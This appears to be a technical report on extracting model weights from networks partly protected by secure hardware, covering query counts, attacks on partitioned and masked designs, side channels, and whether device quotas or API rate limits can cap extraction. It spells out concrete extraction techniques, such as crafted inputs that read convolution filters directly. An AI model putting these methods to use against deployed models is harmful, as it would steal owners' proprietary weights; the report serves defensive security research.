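A convolution applies the same small set of weights, called a filter, at every position of an image-like grid. A 3×3 filter over 64 channels has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights and one bias, or 577 unknowns. On a 56×56 map it produces 3,136 outputs, each giving one equation in the same 577 unknowns. For each filter in the layer, one inference therefore supplies more than five times as many equations as the attacker needs.

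An attacker who chooses the map can read the weights directly. They put a single 1 in each of the 64 channels, each at a different place and spaced seven steps apart, with zeros everywhere else. The nine outputs at and around each 1 are the filter's nine weights for that channel, each plus the bias. Outputs farther from any 1 equal the bias alone.

| Shielded linear layer | Pairs needed | Pairs per inference | Minimum inferences |
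|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 inputs, used once per inference | 4,097 | 1 | 4,097 |
| 4,096 inputs, in a transformer with 512-token prompts | 4,097 | 512 | 9 |
| 3×3 filters, 64 channels, 56×56 map | 577 | 3,136 | 1 |
| 3×3 filters, 512 channels, 7×7 map | 4,609 | 49 | 95 |

A limit counted in inferences can therefore be much weaker than it looks. With 512-token prompts, a cap of 1,000 inferences allows 512,000 pairs, about 125 times as many as the 4,096-input layer requires. Yet the cap is far below the 602,000 queries that the differential attack used on a 784-32-1 network. Shielding more layers of this kind doesn't help much, because one inference supplies pairs for all of them.

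Counting calls to the secure hardware has the opposite problem. A model with a shielded step in each of 32 layers makes at least 32 calls for every token it generates, so a limit on calls has to be high enough to allow ordinary use.

### Blocks that contain a ReLU layer

If the block ends with a ReLU layer, each output is either zero or a linear function of the input. In the 2-2-1 network, both hidden neurons are active at (3, 1), where they return 3 and 2. At (4, 1) they return 4 and 3, and at (3, 2) they return 4 and 1. These three queries give the weights (1, 1) and (1, −1) and the biases −1 and 0. The attacker doesn't need to find a critical point or work out the signs separately.

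In a larger layer, about half of the neurons are inactive at a typical input x. Most of these become active at −x if x is large enough to outweigh the biases. Measuring around both points takes about 2(d + 1) queries for a layer with d inputs, or 8,194 when d = 4,096. This works only if the block accepts negative inputs, which it might never receive in normal use.

If another linear layer follows the ReLU inside the block, every output mixes many neurons and the attacker needs critical points again. The counts for numeric outputs then apply to the block as if it were a small network. The first layer takes 24 to 30 queries per weight, and the second takes one query per hidden neuron plus one more. A block with 1,024 inputs, 4,096 hidden neurons and 1,024 outputs would take 100 million to 126 million pairs, or about 200,000 to 250,000 inferences with 512-token prompts.

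Abad and colleagues show what the attacker gains from reading all the outputs of such a block. When one neuron switches, the change in the slopes has the form

Δ = c·rᵀ

Here r is proportional to the weights leading into the neuron. If the neuron is in the last hidden layer, c is proportional to the weights leading out of it. Every output the neuron affects repeats the pattern r, so the extra outputs help against rounding errors. The researchers say that knowing c does not directly strengthen a full attack, which makes sense because the last layer is already easy to solve. Their shorter measurement could cut the estimate above to about a quarter, but the estimate would still be an extrapolation from much smaller networks. These counts also don't hold for the many transformers that use smoother activation functions than ReLU.

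If the protected block is at the end of the network and returns only a label, the label-only counts apply, with depth measured from the block's input. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives separate counts for the layers of a network with 64 inputs and four hidden layers of 64 neurons. Recovering the weights without their signs took 2^24.3 queries (21 million) for the first layer and 2^30.8 (1.8 billion) for the second. For the third, 2^32.2 queries recovered only 26 of the 64 neurons. An attacker who can send inputs directly to the second layer faces a problem more like recovering the first layer, which took about 1/88 as many queries.

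The same researchers recovered both convolutional layers of LeNet-5, a small image classifier, from labels alone with 2^31.0 (2.1 billion) queries. An earlier attack that read raw scores took 2^27.3 (164 million) queries. If each layer were shielded separately and its output exposed before the ReLU, two inferences would be enough, because each output position gives one equation per filter. The first layer has 26 unknowns per filter and 784 positions, and the second has 151 unknowns per filter and 100 positions.

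### Stolen copies of partitioned networks

Zhang and colleagues tested five published ways of splitting an image classifier between secure hardware and open memory. Their attacker starts from a public model of the same design, copies in whatever weights the device exposes, and trains the result on the labels the device returns. The attacker makes fewer than 500 queries for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The next table gives the results for one network, ResNet-18. TEESlice is the researchers' own design.

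| Design | Inside the secure hardware | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Copy's accuracy, CIFAR-100 | Agreement, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no protection | nothing | 95.9% | 81.6% | 99.7% |
| Serdab | first four layers | 93.9% | 78.0% | 96.1% |
| SOTER | a random 20% of layers | 92.6% | 79.3% | 93.9% |
| ShadowNet | ReLU layers, with the other layers masked | 91.6% | 78.5% | 98.2% |
| Magnitude | the largest 1% of weights | 89.9% | 74.8% | 91.1% |
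| DarkneTZ | last layer | 87.6% | 70.1% | 89.0% |
| TEESlice | all privately trained weights, plus the ReLU layers | 31.4% | 10.9% | 31.7% |
| full protection | everything | 19.9% | 15.4% | 20.2% |

The five older designs protected this network poorly, but results varied in other tests. On a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10, the attacker's copy reached only 14.3% accuracy against Magnitude and 30.9% against Serdab, compared with 12.1% under full protection. The researchers found no reliable way to predict how much of a network a designer must shield.

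The attack needs so few queries because the attacker already has most of the weights. The last layer of a standard ResNet-18 has 512 inputs, so if the device returns numeric outputs, the attacker could solve for that layer's weights exactly from 513 input-output pairs. If it returns only labels, the attacker can only train a replacement layer, but that means learning about 5,000 parameters instead of 11 million.

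An attacker may not need to query the model at all. In *MirrorNet*, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2023) removed the last layer of a LeNet-5 trained on CIFAR-10 and started again from random weights. Training on 1% of the dataset restored the original accuracy within 20 passes through the data. An attacker with a few hundred labelled photographs could do this on another computer, where no rate limit applies.

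The accuracy under full protection probably understates what a determined attacker could achieve. An attacker who starts from a public model and has 500 labelled photographs should normally get much better than 20% accuracy on ten classes. The attack on the partitioned designs was also weaker than it could have been, because it used only labels and not the numbers crossing the boundary. Where a design shields whole linear layers and leaves those numbers unmasked, as Serdab does, the attacker could use them to solve some of the shielded layers exactly.

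TEESlice avoids the main weakness by changing the order of training. The designer leaves a public network exposed and trains small private additions that stay inside the secure hardware, so the exposed weights contain nothing private. The researchers tried budgets from 50 to 30,000 queries and found no significant difference between attacking TEESlice and attacking a fully shielded network. An attacker therefore needs about as many queries against TEESlice as against a whole model attacked from outside.

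### What masking does to the count

Many designs leave a linear layer's weights scrambled in open memory, so that the graphics processor can do the heavy multiplication, and keep the key in the secure hardware. The attacker then has to find the key, which may contain far less information than the weights.

Saini and colleagues attacked a simulated design of this kind, based on a scheme called TransLinkGuard. The secure hardware adds a mask m to a list of numbers a, shuffles the result into a secret order and passes it to the graphics processor. The attacker sees only the shuffled sum.

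If m is chosen afresh and uniformly at random for each query, it acts as a one-time pad, so every possible reply is equally likely whatever a is. Each query gives the attacker d equations but adds d new unknowns, so the derivation above fails however many queries they send.

The hardware must later subtract the mask's effect on the layer's output, however, and for a fresh mask that takes as much work as the multiplication it was trying to avoid. In the researchers' tests on the language model LLaMA-3 8B, fresh masks made the system 37 to 55 times slower. A faster version prepares K fixed mask vectors and their effects in advance, then mixes them in random proportions:

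m = α₁n₁ + α₂n₂ + … + α_K n_K

When the mask always lies in the same K-dimensional space, the attacker can first learn that space by sending zeros about K times. They then send a 1 in each of the d positions in turn, filter out the mask and find where the 1 ended up. The attack takes about d + K queries per layer. Its success rate jumped from zero to 100% once the first stage reached K queries.

| Model | Shuffled positions (d) | Calls for one layer, with K = 10 |
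|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 14,336 | 14,346 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 21,514 |
| LLaMA-3 70B | 28,672 | 28,682 |
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 53,248 | 53,258 |

Adding more mask vectors barely increases the number of calls the attack needs. For LLaMA-3 8B on a device with 128 MB of secure memory, memory limits the number of mask vectors, K, to about 56, which would raise the count from 14,346 to 14,392. The same method works against the second shuffle in each layer, which covers 4,096 positions, so attacking all 32 layers should take about 590,000 calls. If each token requires one call for each of the two shuffles in every layer, or 64 calls in total, ordinary use reaches that number after about 9,200 tokens.

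A better attack might need far fewer queries than these counts, because a shuffle of 14,336 positions contains about 177,000 bits of information and one reply contains up to 444,000. A cap of 14,000 calls per layer would therefore be a poor defence.

Changing the key regularly doesn't always help, because each change can give the attacker another view of the same weights. Zhou and colleagues studied schemes that hide weights by reordering columns, rescaling them, altering a few entries or adding a mask with a simple structure. Their attack records several masked versions of the weights as the keys change and compares them with the public model from which the owner started. It then uses queries only to label a small training set, and it produced accurate copies despite three recent schemes, ArrowCloak, TSQP and LoRO. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* describes another attack on ArrowCloak.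 Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme, which reduced the copies' accuracy to about what an attacker could achieve without the exposed weights, but they tested it only against their existing attack and don't claim that it is secure in general.

*Amulet* (2025) makes the stronger claim that no number of queries reveals anything about the masked weights. It argues that because one query gives the attacker no information, many queries don't either. This follows only if the masks are independent from one query to the next. In the design that Saini and colleagues broke, a single masked reply also reveals very little, and the weakness appears only when the attacker combines several replies. Even if Amulet's masking is perfect, the model still returns labels, so the label-only query counts for whole networks apply.

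TEESlice uses true one-time pads, whose effects are computed in advance, either by the provider or during idle time. Each pad works once, so a device that runs out must stop or obtain more. If the provider supplies the pads, their number effectively caps the number of inferences. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the device could request a new batch when less than 5% remain, which would remove the cap unless the provider limits the requests.

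### Side channels as a substitute for queries

A side channel is information that a computation leaks through its timing, memory use, power consumption or radio emissions. It can reveal what happens inside a shielded block even when the block returns nothing useful.

Spielman, Oswald and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Functions Considered Harmful*, attacked a small network with 11 inputs inside Intel's secure hardware, using only software. Common code for the exponential function takes different paths for different input ranges. The attacker controls the operating system, so they can watch which memory pages the code touches and adjust the network's input until the path changes. After some calibration, about 20 runs per first-layer weight gave an average error below 1%, and 55 gave more than five correct decimal places. That is similar to the differential attack's 24 to 30 queries per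 weight, but this attacker never reads the network's output. The method recovered all the first-layer parameters but only some of the deeper ones.

Physical measurements can do the same for ReLU networks that return only labels. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (Coqueret, Carbone and colleagues, 2024) used a microcontroller's electromagnetic emissions to tell whether each neuron was active. The attacker can then find a neuron's critical points anywhere, instead of only where they meet the decision boundary. The copy of a 1.7-million-parameter network agreed with the original on 93.2% of inputs, and the copy of a shortened MobileNet, a network designed for phones, agreed on 88.4%.

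The saving could be large. A neuron with 784 inputs has 784 weights and a bias, which 784 critical points are enough to determine up to scale. Finding each point by binary search takes about 47 queries, so the neuron takes roughly 37,000, compared with 265,000 for a single intersection point in the label-only attack. One measurement may also show the states of many neurons. But the attacker may have to repeat each query several times if the equipment is noisy.

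Reading the weights from power consumption looks much harder. Qaiss and colleagues simulated an attacker who measures power without noise and wants only a working copy of the network. Each measurement, or trace, records one inference. An eight-layer image classifier took 5,000 traces and the 11-layer VGG-11 took 20,000, while 200,000 were not enough for ResNet-18. The count grew exponentially with depth but depended little on the number of weights, because each trace contains information about every multiplication. The same kind of attack recovers an AES encryption key from fewer than ten traces.

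With a realistic amount of noise, the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. Coqueret and colleagues' attack succeeded partly because it reads whether a neuron is active, which is a single yes-or-no fact. A weight's digits leave a much fainter mark on the power consumption, especially in 16-bit arithmetic, where rounding can make several candidate weights look identical.

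## Request rates that device applications need and secure hardware can enforce

An application that runs a model only when its user types a word or unlocks a phone needs a few hundred inferences a day. One that processes video or listens for a wake word needs tens of thousands to several million. Secure hardware in phones already strictly limits failed unlock attempts, but the counters it uses stop at small numbers, and app developers have little access to them.

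### How often applications run a model

Two of the workloads in the table below come from *Smart at what cost?* (2021), which measured the energy use of models from Android apps. It assumes that a keyboard runs its prediction model once for each new word and that a user types 275 words a day, based on statistics about WhatsApp messages. For background effects in video calls, it assumes 15 frames a second for one hour.

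The other rows are illustrations rather than measurements. The camera rows assume either one hour of use a day or continuous use. The wake-word detector, which listens for the phrase that activates a voice assistant, checks the sound ten times a second. The phone's owner unlocks it 100 times a day, with one inference each time, and the language model writes 50 replies a day of 200 tokens each. The last column assumes a device lasts four years.

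| Application | Peak inferences per second | Inferences per day | Inferences in four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| face or fingerprint unlocking | 1 | 100 | 146,000 |
| keyboard prediction | 1 | 275 | 401,500 |
| language model, one inference per generated token | 20 | 10,000 | 14.6 million |
| background effects, one hour a day | 15 | 54,000 | 79 million |
| camera at 30 frames a second, one hour a day | 30 | 108,000 | 158 million |
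| camera at 60 frames a second, one hour a day | 60 | 216,000 | 315 million |
| wake-word detection, always on | 10 | 864,000 | 1.26 billion |
| camera at 30 frames a second, always on | 30 | 2.59 million | 3.78 billion |
| camera at 60 frames a second, always on | 60 | 5.18 million | 7.57 billion |

A rate limit has to allow the peak rate, which can be far above the average. A keyboard limited to one prediction a second could make 86,400 a day, which is 314 times what the average typist in the table needs. The same ratio is 24 for the one-hour video call and 1 for a camera that runs continuously. Adding a daily quota therefore greatly reduces the number of queries the keyboard can make in a day, but doesn't reduce the number for continuous video.

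The quota also has to suit heavy users. The 275 words cover only an average person's messages. A keyboard that updates its prediction after every letter would also run the model several times as often. A quota of ten times the average, or 2,750 predictions a day, would allow about 4 million predictions over four years.

The size of a language model's rate limit depends on whether it counts requests or generated tokens. The same day's use is 50 requests or 10,000 generated tokens, but a quota of 50 requests restricts very little if each request can be thousands of tokens long.

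Battery life limits honest users too. In *Smart at what cost?*, an hour of background effects with the median model used 456 to 620 mAh, depending on the processor. A common 4,000 mAh battery would last six to nine hours if the phone did nothing else, enough for about 350,000 to 470,000 frames at 15 frames a second. A quota of 500,000 a day would therefore rarely affect anyone running on battery power. An attacker can keep the phone plugged in, but a limit of 15 frames a second would already hold them to 1.3 million frames a day, so adding the quota would cut their total by less than two-thirds. Without the rate limit they could go faster, since throughput on the phones in the same study rose almost in proportion to batch size, up to the largest batch of 25 inputs.

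Google already limits use of Gemini Nano, its language model for phones. According to Google's *Overview of the ML Kit GenAI APIs*, each app has a short-term quota and a longer one, for example daily, and only the app in the foreground can use the model. The overview gives no numbers for either quota. The error code for the longer quota refers to battery use, so that quota is probably meant mainly to save power rather than to protect the weights. Because each app has its own quotas, a phone's owner could install several apps and use up their quotas in turn. An Android system service enforces the quotas, and an owner who controls the operating system might be able to change that service.

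### Limits on unlocking a phone

Phones have enforced limits on unlock attempts for years. According to Apple's *Optic ID, Face ID, Touch ID, passcodes, and passwords*, a device requires the passcode after five failed face or fingerprint matches. Apple puts the chance that a random person's face unlocks someone else's phone at less than one in a million, so a stranger's chance over five attempts is less than about five in a million.

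Android's rules for biometric unlocking vary with the sensor. An older version of the Android Open Source Project's compatibility requirements sets a wait of at least 30 seconds after five false attempts, which on its own would still allow up to 14,400 attempts a day. The weakest class of sensor falls back to a PIN, pattern or password after three wrong attempts, according to the project's *Measure biometric unlock security*.

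The limits on PINs and passwords are closer to a lifetime cap. A phone that met the minimum requirements of Android 16 allowed up to 110 guesses in 24 hours and 1,800 in five years. The Android Open Source Project explains that this was too many because people choose common PINs, and 100 well-chosen guesses unlock 16.2% of real-world PINs and 35.5% of patterns. A later release of Android 16 reduced the limits to 12 guesses in 24 hours and 19 in five years, and allows no more after the twentieth wrong guess.

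Such a strict policy would lock out too many honest users if it counted every mistake. On some devices, Android therefore ignores repeats of the same wrong guess, keeping up to five recent guesses in memory. A device that limits model queries could similarly return a stored answer when a query is repeated exactly. This would help few camera users, since two frames are almost never identical.

These unlocking limits defend poorly against extraction because they count only failures. A thief trying to unlock a phone fails nearly every time, but someone extracting a model may be the phone's owner, who can match their own face as often as they like. After five failures, they can type the passcode and continue. Apple's hardware resets its passcode counter to zero after a correct entry, and Android restarts its schedule when the user sets a new PIN.

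A limit against extraction would have to count successful matches as well. Even so, a tight limit could work for unlocking. A quota of 1,000 inferences a day would allow ten times the use shown in the table, and anyone who reached it could still type their passcode.

A camera running at 30 frames a second would use up the same quota in 33 seconds, and often nothing can take the model's place. A car that stopped recognising pedestrians because its quota had run out would be dangerous. A limit for continuous video therefore has to allow all 2.59 million inferences a day.

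### Counting queries on the attacker's own device

The owner of a device can change its operating system, cut its power and copy its storage, so the secure hardware has to do the counting itself. For each query, it would:

1. Read a protected counter and refuse the query if the counter has reached the limit.
2. Write the increased count to protected storage.
3. Run the model and release the answer.

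The hardware must record a query before answering it, because an attacker could otherwise read the answer and cut the power before the query was recorded. The Android Open Source Project's *Gatekeeper* requires the part of Android that checks passwords inside secure hardware to write the failure counter before checking a password. This stops attackers who disable the phone's flash storage just after submitting a guess. Apple's Secure Enclave, a separate security processor, works with a storage chip that also increases its counter first, according to Apple's *The Secure Enclave*.

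Encryption alone doesn't protect the counter from a rollback attack, in which the owner restores an old copy of it. Suppose the secure hardware saves an encrypted file recording that the owner has made no queries. The owner copies the file, makes 1,000 queries, then puts the old copy back. The file is genuine, so the hardware decrypts it and starts again from zero. *MLCapsule* (Hanzlik, Salem and colleagues, 2018) points out that SGX, Intel's secure hardware, is vulnerable to this attack because the saved state passes through software that the owner controls.

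The usual remedy is a monotonic counter, a number in hardware that can only go up. As *ROTE* (Matetic, 2017) illustrates, the saved file carries a copy of that number, and the secure hardware accepts the file only if the two match. Restoring an old file then fails because the hardware counter has since increased. Many phones also have a Replay Protected Memory Block, a part of the flash storage designed to reject old data. Android's password checker can use this block if ordinary secure storage is too slow.

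Several machines can also keep track of one another's state. In *ROTE*, an attacker has to reset all the participating machines to roll any of them back. This works well for a company's servers, but a phone's owner may own all the other machines too. To restrict the owner, the provider would have to run some of the machines, so the phone would need a connection.

### Clocks, restarts and time offline

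A lifetime cap needs only a counter, but a rate limit or daily quota also needs a clock that the owner can't change. Android's calendar time comes from outside the secure hardware, and the Android Open Source Project suggests that hardware enforcing an expiry date would need to get the time from a trusted remote server. A quota doesn't need the date if the hardware can measure elapsed time. Android's password checker requires a secure clock that never runs backwards and keeps running while the phone sleeps.

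In Linaro's copy of Android's password-checking code, the secure clock counts milliseconds since the phone started. After a restart, a rate limit that uses such a clock can't measure how long the phone was off.

If a token bucket starts full after every restart, an attacker can get more queries by restarting the phone repeatedly. With a burst allowance of 100 and a restart every 30 seconds, they get 288,000 queries a day, however low the normal rate is. If the bucket starts empty, restarting doesn't give them extra queries, but an honest user has to wait for it to refill. A fairer design saves the token count in rollback-protected storage and adds new tokens only while the phone is on.

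Apple limits passcode guesses with delays that rise from one minute after the fourth wrong attempt to eight hours after the ninth, and restarting the phone during a delay restarts the timer, according to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*. The tenth wrong attempt disables an iPhone until the user connects it to a Mac or PC.

Apple also limits the rate of passcode guesses without relying on a clock. Each check repeats a computation enough times to take about 80 milliseconds, and the computation uses a secret unique to the device, so an attacker can't move it to a faster computer. This limits a device to at most 12.5 checks a second, or about 1.1 million a day. Adding the same delay to a model would hardly bother someone using a keyboard, but it would prevent the model from processing video at 30 frames a second, which allows only 33 milliseconds per frame.

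Android's specification for hardware-protected keys includes a minimum number of seconds between uses and a maximum number of uses per boot. A designer could apply these limits to inference by making every inference require a key. The minimum gap has no burst allowance and is too coarse for video, since even a one-second gap allows at most one inference a second. The hardware may also lose the record of the last use when the phone restarts. A limit of 1,000 uses per boot would allow 2.88 million a day if the attacker restarted the phone every 30 seconds. Neither limit is available to ordinary apps.

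### How many writes protected storage can take

Flash storage wears out with repeated writing, so recording every query would shorten its life. In *Failure mode of protected storage with faulty NV counters?*, a mailing-list discussion, a developer puts the endurance of some microcontrollers' built-in storage at about 100,000 writes per memory word, and that of some secure tags at over a million. These figures give a sense of scale, though they aren't for phone parts. With one write per inference, a camera at 30 frames a second would reach 100,000 writes in 56 minutes and a million in a little over nine hours. The keyboard in the table would take a year to reach 100,000 and ten years to reach a million.

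The hardware can reduce wear by reserving queries in blocks. It adds 1,000 to the stored counter before releasing any answers, then counts those 1,000 queries in secure memory. With 100,000 writes, it can cover 100 million queries, enough for a camera running at 30 frames a second for an hour a day for two and a half years. Spreading the writes across several memory words raises the query total further.

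If the phone loses power, the rest of the block is lost, because the hardware has no record of how many queries the owner had made. A block of 1,000 queries lasts 33 seconds for video but more than three days for a keyboard. A keyboard should therefore use smaller blocks, which is practical because it runs the model so rarely.

Some counters have much lower limits. Microchip's *Monotonic Counter* describes a security chip whose only counter stops at 10,000. Intel limits each small trusted program on its security engine to 100 counter increases or resets per period, which its documentation calls an epoch, to avoid wearing out the flash. If the counter increases once per 1,000 inferences, that allows 100,000 inferences per epoch, enough for less than an hour of video at 30 frames a second.

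### What current hardware supports

The next table compares the main platforms. Arm's TrustZone runs a protected system alongside the normal one on the same processor, and Intel's SGX creates protected areas called enclaves within ordinary programs.

| Platform | Counter | Clock | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android phones with TrustZone | password failures, kept in secure storage or replay-protected flash; some devices also have limited-use keys | secure clock that runs during sleep | ordinary apps can't set rate or per-boot limits on keys |
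| SGX on Windows 10 | monotonic counters from a separate engine | seconds since a reference point | unexpected events can erase the counters or reset the clock |
| SGX on Linux | no built-in service since version 2.9 of Intel's development kit | no built-in service | needs a separate security chip or a remote server |
| Apple devices first released in fall 2020 or later | 8-bit passcode counter in a separate storage chip | delays enforced by the Secure Enclave | the counter can't go above 255 |

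The limited-use keys that Wu documented look closest to a lifetime cap. A provider could tie each inference or block of inferences to one use of a key, but can't count on every phone to support this.

Intel designed its counters and clock partly for a very similar problem. Cen and Zhang's *Trusted Time and Monotonic Counters with Intel Software Guard Extensions Platform Services* gives the example of a film licence that allows a fixed number of viewings, and Intel's development kit included sample code for such a policy. SGX has no counter or timer of its own, so a separate security engine on the same computer provides both.

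The enclave can detect some failures but can't always recover from them. If someone replaces the clock's battery, for example, the clock returns a new identifier to signal that the elapsed time can't be trusted. If the counter database is corrupted, the service starts a new one and all existing counters disappear. The developer then has to choose between refusing further queries, which locks out honest users, and starting a new count, which lets an attacker who can cause the failure reset the query limit.

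Support for these services has also shrunk. Intel says in its 2021 support article *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces* that it removed them from Linux but kept them on Windows 10, and that enclaves on server hardware can't use them. It suggests getting counters from a Trusted Platform Module (a separate security chip) and trusted time from a remote source. Calls to these sources go through ordinary software, so the enclave needs a way to check that the owner hasn't altered the replies.

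### What each limit costs honest users

| Limit | What it requires | What an honest user experiences when it is too tight |
|---|---|---|
| rate limit | a secure clock | dropped frames or a short wait |
| daily quota | a secure clock and a counter that survives restarts | the feature stops until the quota refills |
| lifetime cap | a counter that survives restarts | the feature stops permanently |
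| renewal by a server | contact with the provider | the feature stops if the device stays offline too long or the provider closes the service |

A lifetime cap is the easiest limit to enforce because it doesn't need a clock, but it causes the worst failures. Heavy users reach it first, and the previous owner of a used phone may have used up most of the allowance. Malware could also use it up on purpose. Apple faced a similar problem with limits on password attempts on Macs. It stops enforcing them from login until the next restart, so that malware can't cause permanent data loss by guessing passwords.

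A daily quota avoids permanent failure and works offline. It suits keyboard prediction especially well, because a keyboard that reaches its quota still types and only stops suggesting words. Reaching the quota would be much more annoying in a video call, where background blur might fail partway through and show a room the user wanted to hide.

A lifetime cap on queries is more practical if a server can renew it. The provider authorises a block of queries, and the phone requests another when it runs low. At 275 words a day, 100,000 queries would last the average typist about a year. If a phone uses a year's supply in a day, the provider can detect this and refuse to authorise more. But if the provider always renews automatically, the cap has no effect.

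A server can also handle much of the rollback prevention. The secure hardware generates a fresh random number, and the provider signs an authorisation that includes it. The hardware keeps the remaining allowance only in protected memory and generates a new number after every restart, so old authorisations no longer work. The phone then doesn't need a permanent counter, but it can't run the model after a restart until it contacts the server. That would be acceptable for many phone apps but not for a camera or vehicle that has to start without a connection.

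### Published designs that count queries

MLCapsule is the closest published design to a query cap in secure hardware. It lets a company sell predictions from a model running on the customer's computer. The whole model runs inside an SGX enclave, which either counts queries and stops at a prepaid total or requires the provider's signature for each query. The second method needs a connection for every prediction, which gives up one of the main advantages of running the model locally.

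Hanzlik and colleagues wanted the local model to reveal no more than the same model on a remote server. An attacker could still extract the model through ordinary queries, so they also put a defence against model stealing inside the enclave. Their design assumes that the hardware or other machines will protect the query counter from rollback. They built their prototype on SGX but warned against using the SGX hardware of the time, because another research team had found an attack that compromised the whole system.

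No published partitioning scheme appears to enforce a query limit (MLCapsule isn't a partitioning scheme). Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker makes few queries but don't give the device a way to enforce this. TEESlice's one-time pads would cap queries only if the provider restricted refills.

In a partitioned model, the counter would have to be at the entrance to the shielded block and count every input in a batch or prompt.

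## Request rates, quotas and prices of prediction services

A provider that runs a model on its own machines can count every request without the protected clocks and counters that a device needs. OpenAI and Anthropic still allow even small paying customers thousands of requests a minute. Prices and monthly spending caps usually restrict queries much more than these request limits do.

### Published limits for language models

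Providers sort customers into tiers and move them up as they spend more. The table gives the lowest and highest tiers that had published limits in the last months of 2026. The figures come from the *GPT-6 Astra* page of OpenAI's developer documentation and from the rate-limit pages of Anthropic and Google. A batch queue holds requests that don't need an immediate answer.

| Model | Tier | Requests per minute | Tokens per minute | Batch queue | Spending limit |
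|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Build | 5,000 | 1 million | 3 million tokens | varies by customer |
| GPT-6 Astra | Grow | 15,000 | 40 million | 15 billion tokens | varies by customer |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Start | 4,000 | 500,000 in, 100,000 out | 200,000 requests | $500 a month |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Scale | 13,000 | 4 million in, 800,000 out | 500,000 requests | $200,000 a month |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tier 1 | not public | not public | 3 million tokens | $10 per 10 minutes, $250 billing cap |
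| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Tier 3 | not public | not public | 1 billion tokens | $200 per 10 minutes, billing cap of $20,000 to over $100,000 |

OpenAI's current top model has the same token limits as GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *Compare models*. Google shows customers their limits on requests per minute and per day only in their accounts, and the daily count resets at midnight Pacific time. Anthropic lists monthly caps but no daily ones. It starts some new customers in an Evaluation tier, whose lower limits it doesn't publish.

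Reaching a high tier doesn't cost much. A customer who has bought $500 of credit gets OpenAI's highest public limits, according to the software vendor Respan. Google's Tier 3 requires $1,000 in payments and a 30-day wait after the first payment.

### Prices per million tokens and per thousand requests

Language-model providers charge separately for input and output tokens, so the price of a request depends on its length. The next table gives prices for two kinds of request. The short one has 200 input tokens and a five-token answer, enough to sort a paragraph into a category. The long one has 500 input tokens and a 1,000-token reply, closer to the exchanges companies collect for distillation.

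| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | 1,000 short requests | 1,000 long requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10.00 | $50.00 | $2.25 | $55.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $40.00 | $1.80 | $44.00 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $20.00 | $0.90 | $22.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $10.00 | $0.45 | $11.00 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | $0.17 | $4.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $0.30 | $2.50 | $0.07 | $2.65 |
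| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.55 |

The Flash and Flash-Lite prices come from Google, which plans to double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. The GPT-6 Luna price comes from OpenAI, and the Claude price, which is for the model before Fable 5.2, comes from the trade publication Forkast. The table's Gemini 4 Argon price is the one that took effect on December 1, according to CostBench's *All Google Gemini API Plans & Pricing*. Google Cloud lists the same pair of prices in the Gemini 4 family.

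These amounts exclude hidden reasoning tokens, which Google charges for at the output rate. If a model reasons for 500 tokens before giving a five-token answer, the short request costs many times more than the table shows.

Customers who can wait for answers pay less, and an attacker collecting training data can usually wait. OpenAI and Google both charge half price for batch requests, and OpenAI takes 40% off eligible background requests if the customer allows eight hours for an answer.

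Image-classification services charge by the image. In 2025, the general labelling services of Google, Amazon and Microsoft cost about $1 to $1.50 per 1,000 images, with discounts for customers who sent millions a month. The price per image is close to what a short request to a top language model costs now. Google's default limit was 1,800 requests a minute.

### Which limit a customer reaches first

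Anthropic's Start tier allows 4,000 requests a minute to Claude Fable 5.2, but a customer can reach that rate only if replies average 25 tokens or fewer, because the tier also limits output tokens. With 1,000-token replies, the output limit allows 100 requests a minute on the Start tier and 800 on the Scale tier.

The monthly spending cap is tighter still. A long request to Fable 5.1, which has the same rate limits, costs 5.5 cents. A Start customer sending 100 a minute would reach the $500 cap in about an hour and a half, after roughly 9,100 requests. Anthropic then refuses further requests until the next month unless the customer gets a higher limit. Spread over a month, 9,100 requests is about one every five minutes. A Scale customer could send about 3.6 million long requests before reaching its cap, which would take just over three days at the maximum rate.

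Google's limits work similarly. A Tier 1 customer who spent $10 every ten minutes would reach the $250 billing cap in a little over four hours.

The limits on requests and tokens are also looser than they look. OpenAI advises customers who reach the request limit to put several tasks into each request. Anthropic doesn't count input tokens toward its limit if it has recently stored them for reuse, as with instructions repeated at the start of every prompt. If 80% of a customer's input is stored text, a limit of 2 million input tokens a minute allows 10 million in total.

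OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict sudden increases in traffic. As a rule of thumb, OpenAI tells customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. At that pace, traffic can grow from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in a little over two hours, so the rule would barely delay an attack that lasts for days.

### Why providers set the limits where they do

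OpenAI says it limits request rates to prevent abuse, share access fairly and manage the load on its machines. Its example of abuse is someone flooding the service to overload it. Google and Anthropic give similar reasons and add that some limits protect customers from unexpected bills. None of the three companies mentions extraction as a reason.

Revenue matters too, because a provider earns more when its best customers can send more. This is presumably why the tiers rise with spending.

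The limits have also grown quickly. OpenAI raised the GPT-5 limit on its lowest paid tier from 30,000 to 500,000 tokens a minute (Willison 2025, *gpt-5 and gpt-5-mini rate limit updates*). That tier now allows a million tokens a minute for OpenAI's top model. Anthropic's top public tier allowed 2 million input tokens a minute at the time and now allows 4 million for Fable 5.2 and 10 million for Opus 5.5.

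Opus 5.5 has higher token limits than Fable 5.2 in every tier. Growth on this scale suggests that providers base the limits on their computing capacity, not on the number of queries an attack needs.

### An honest customer with nine million requests a month

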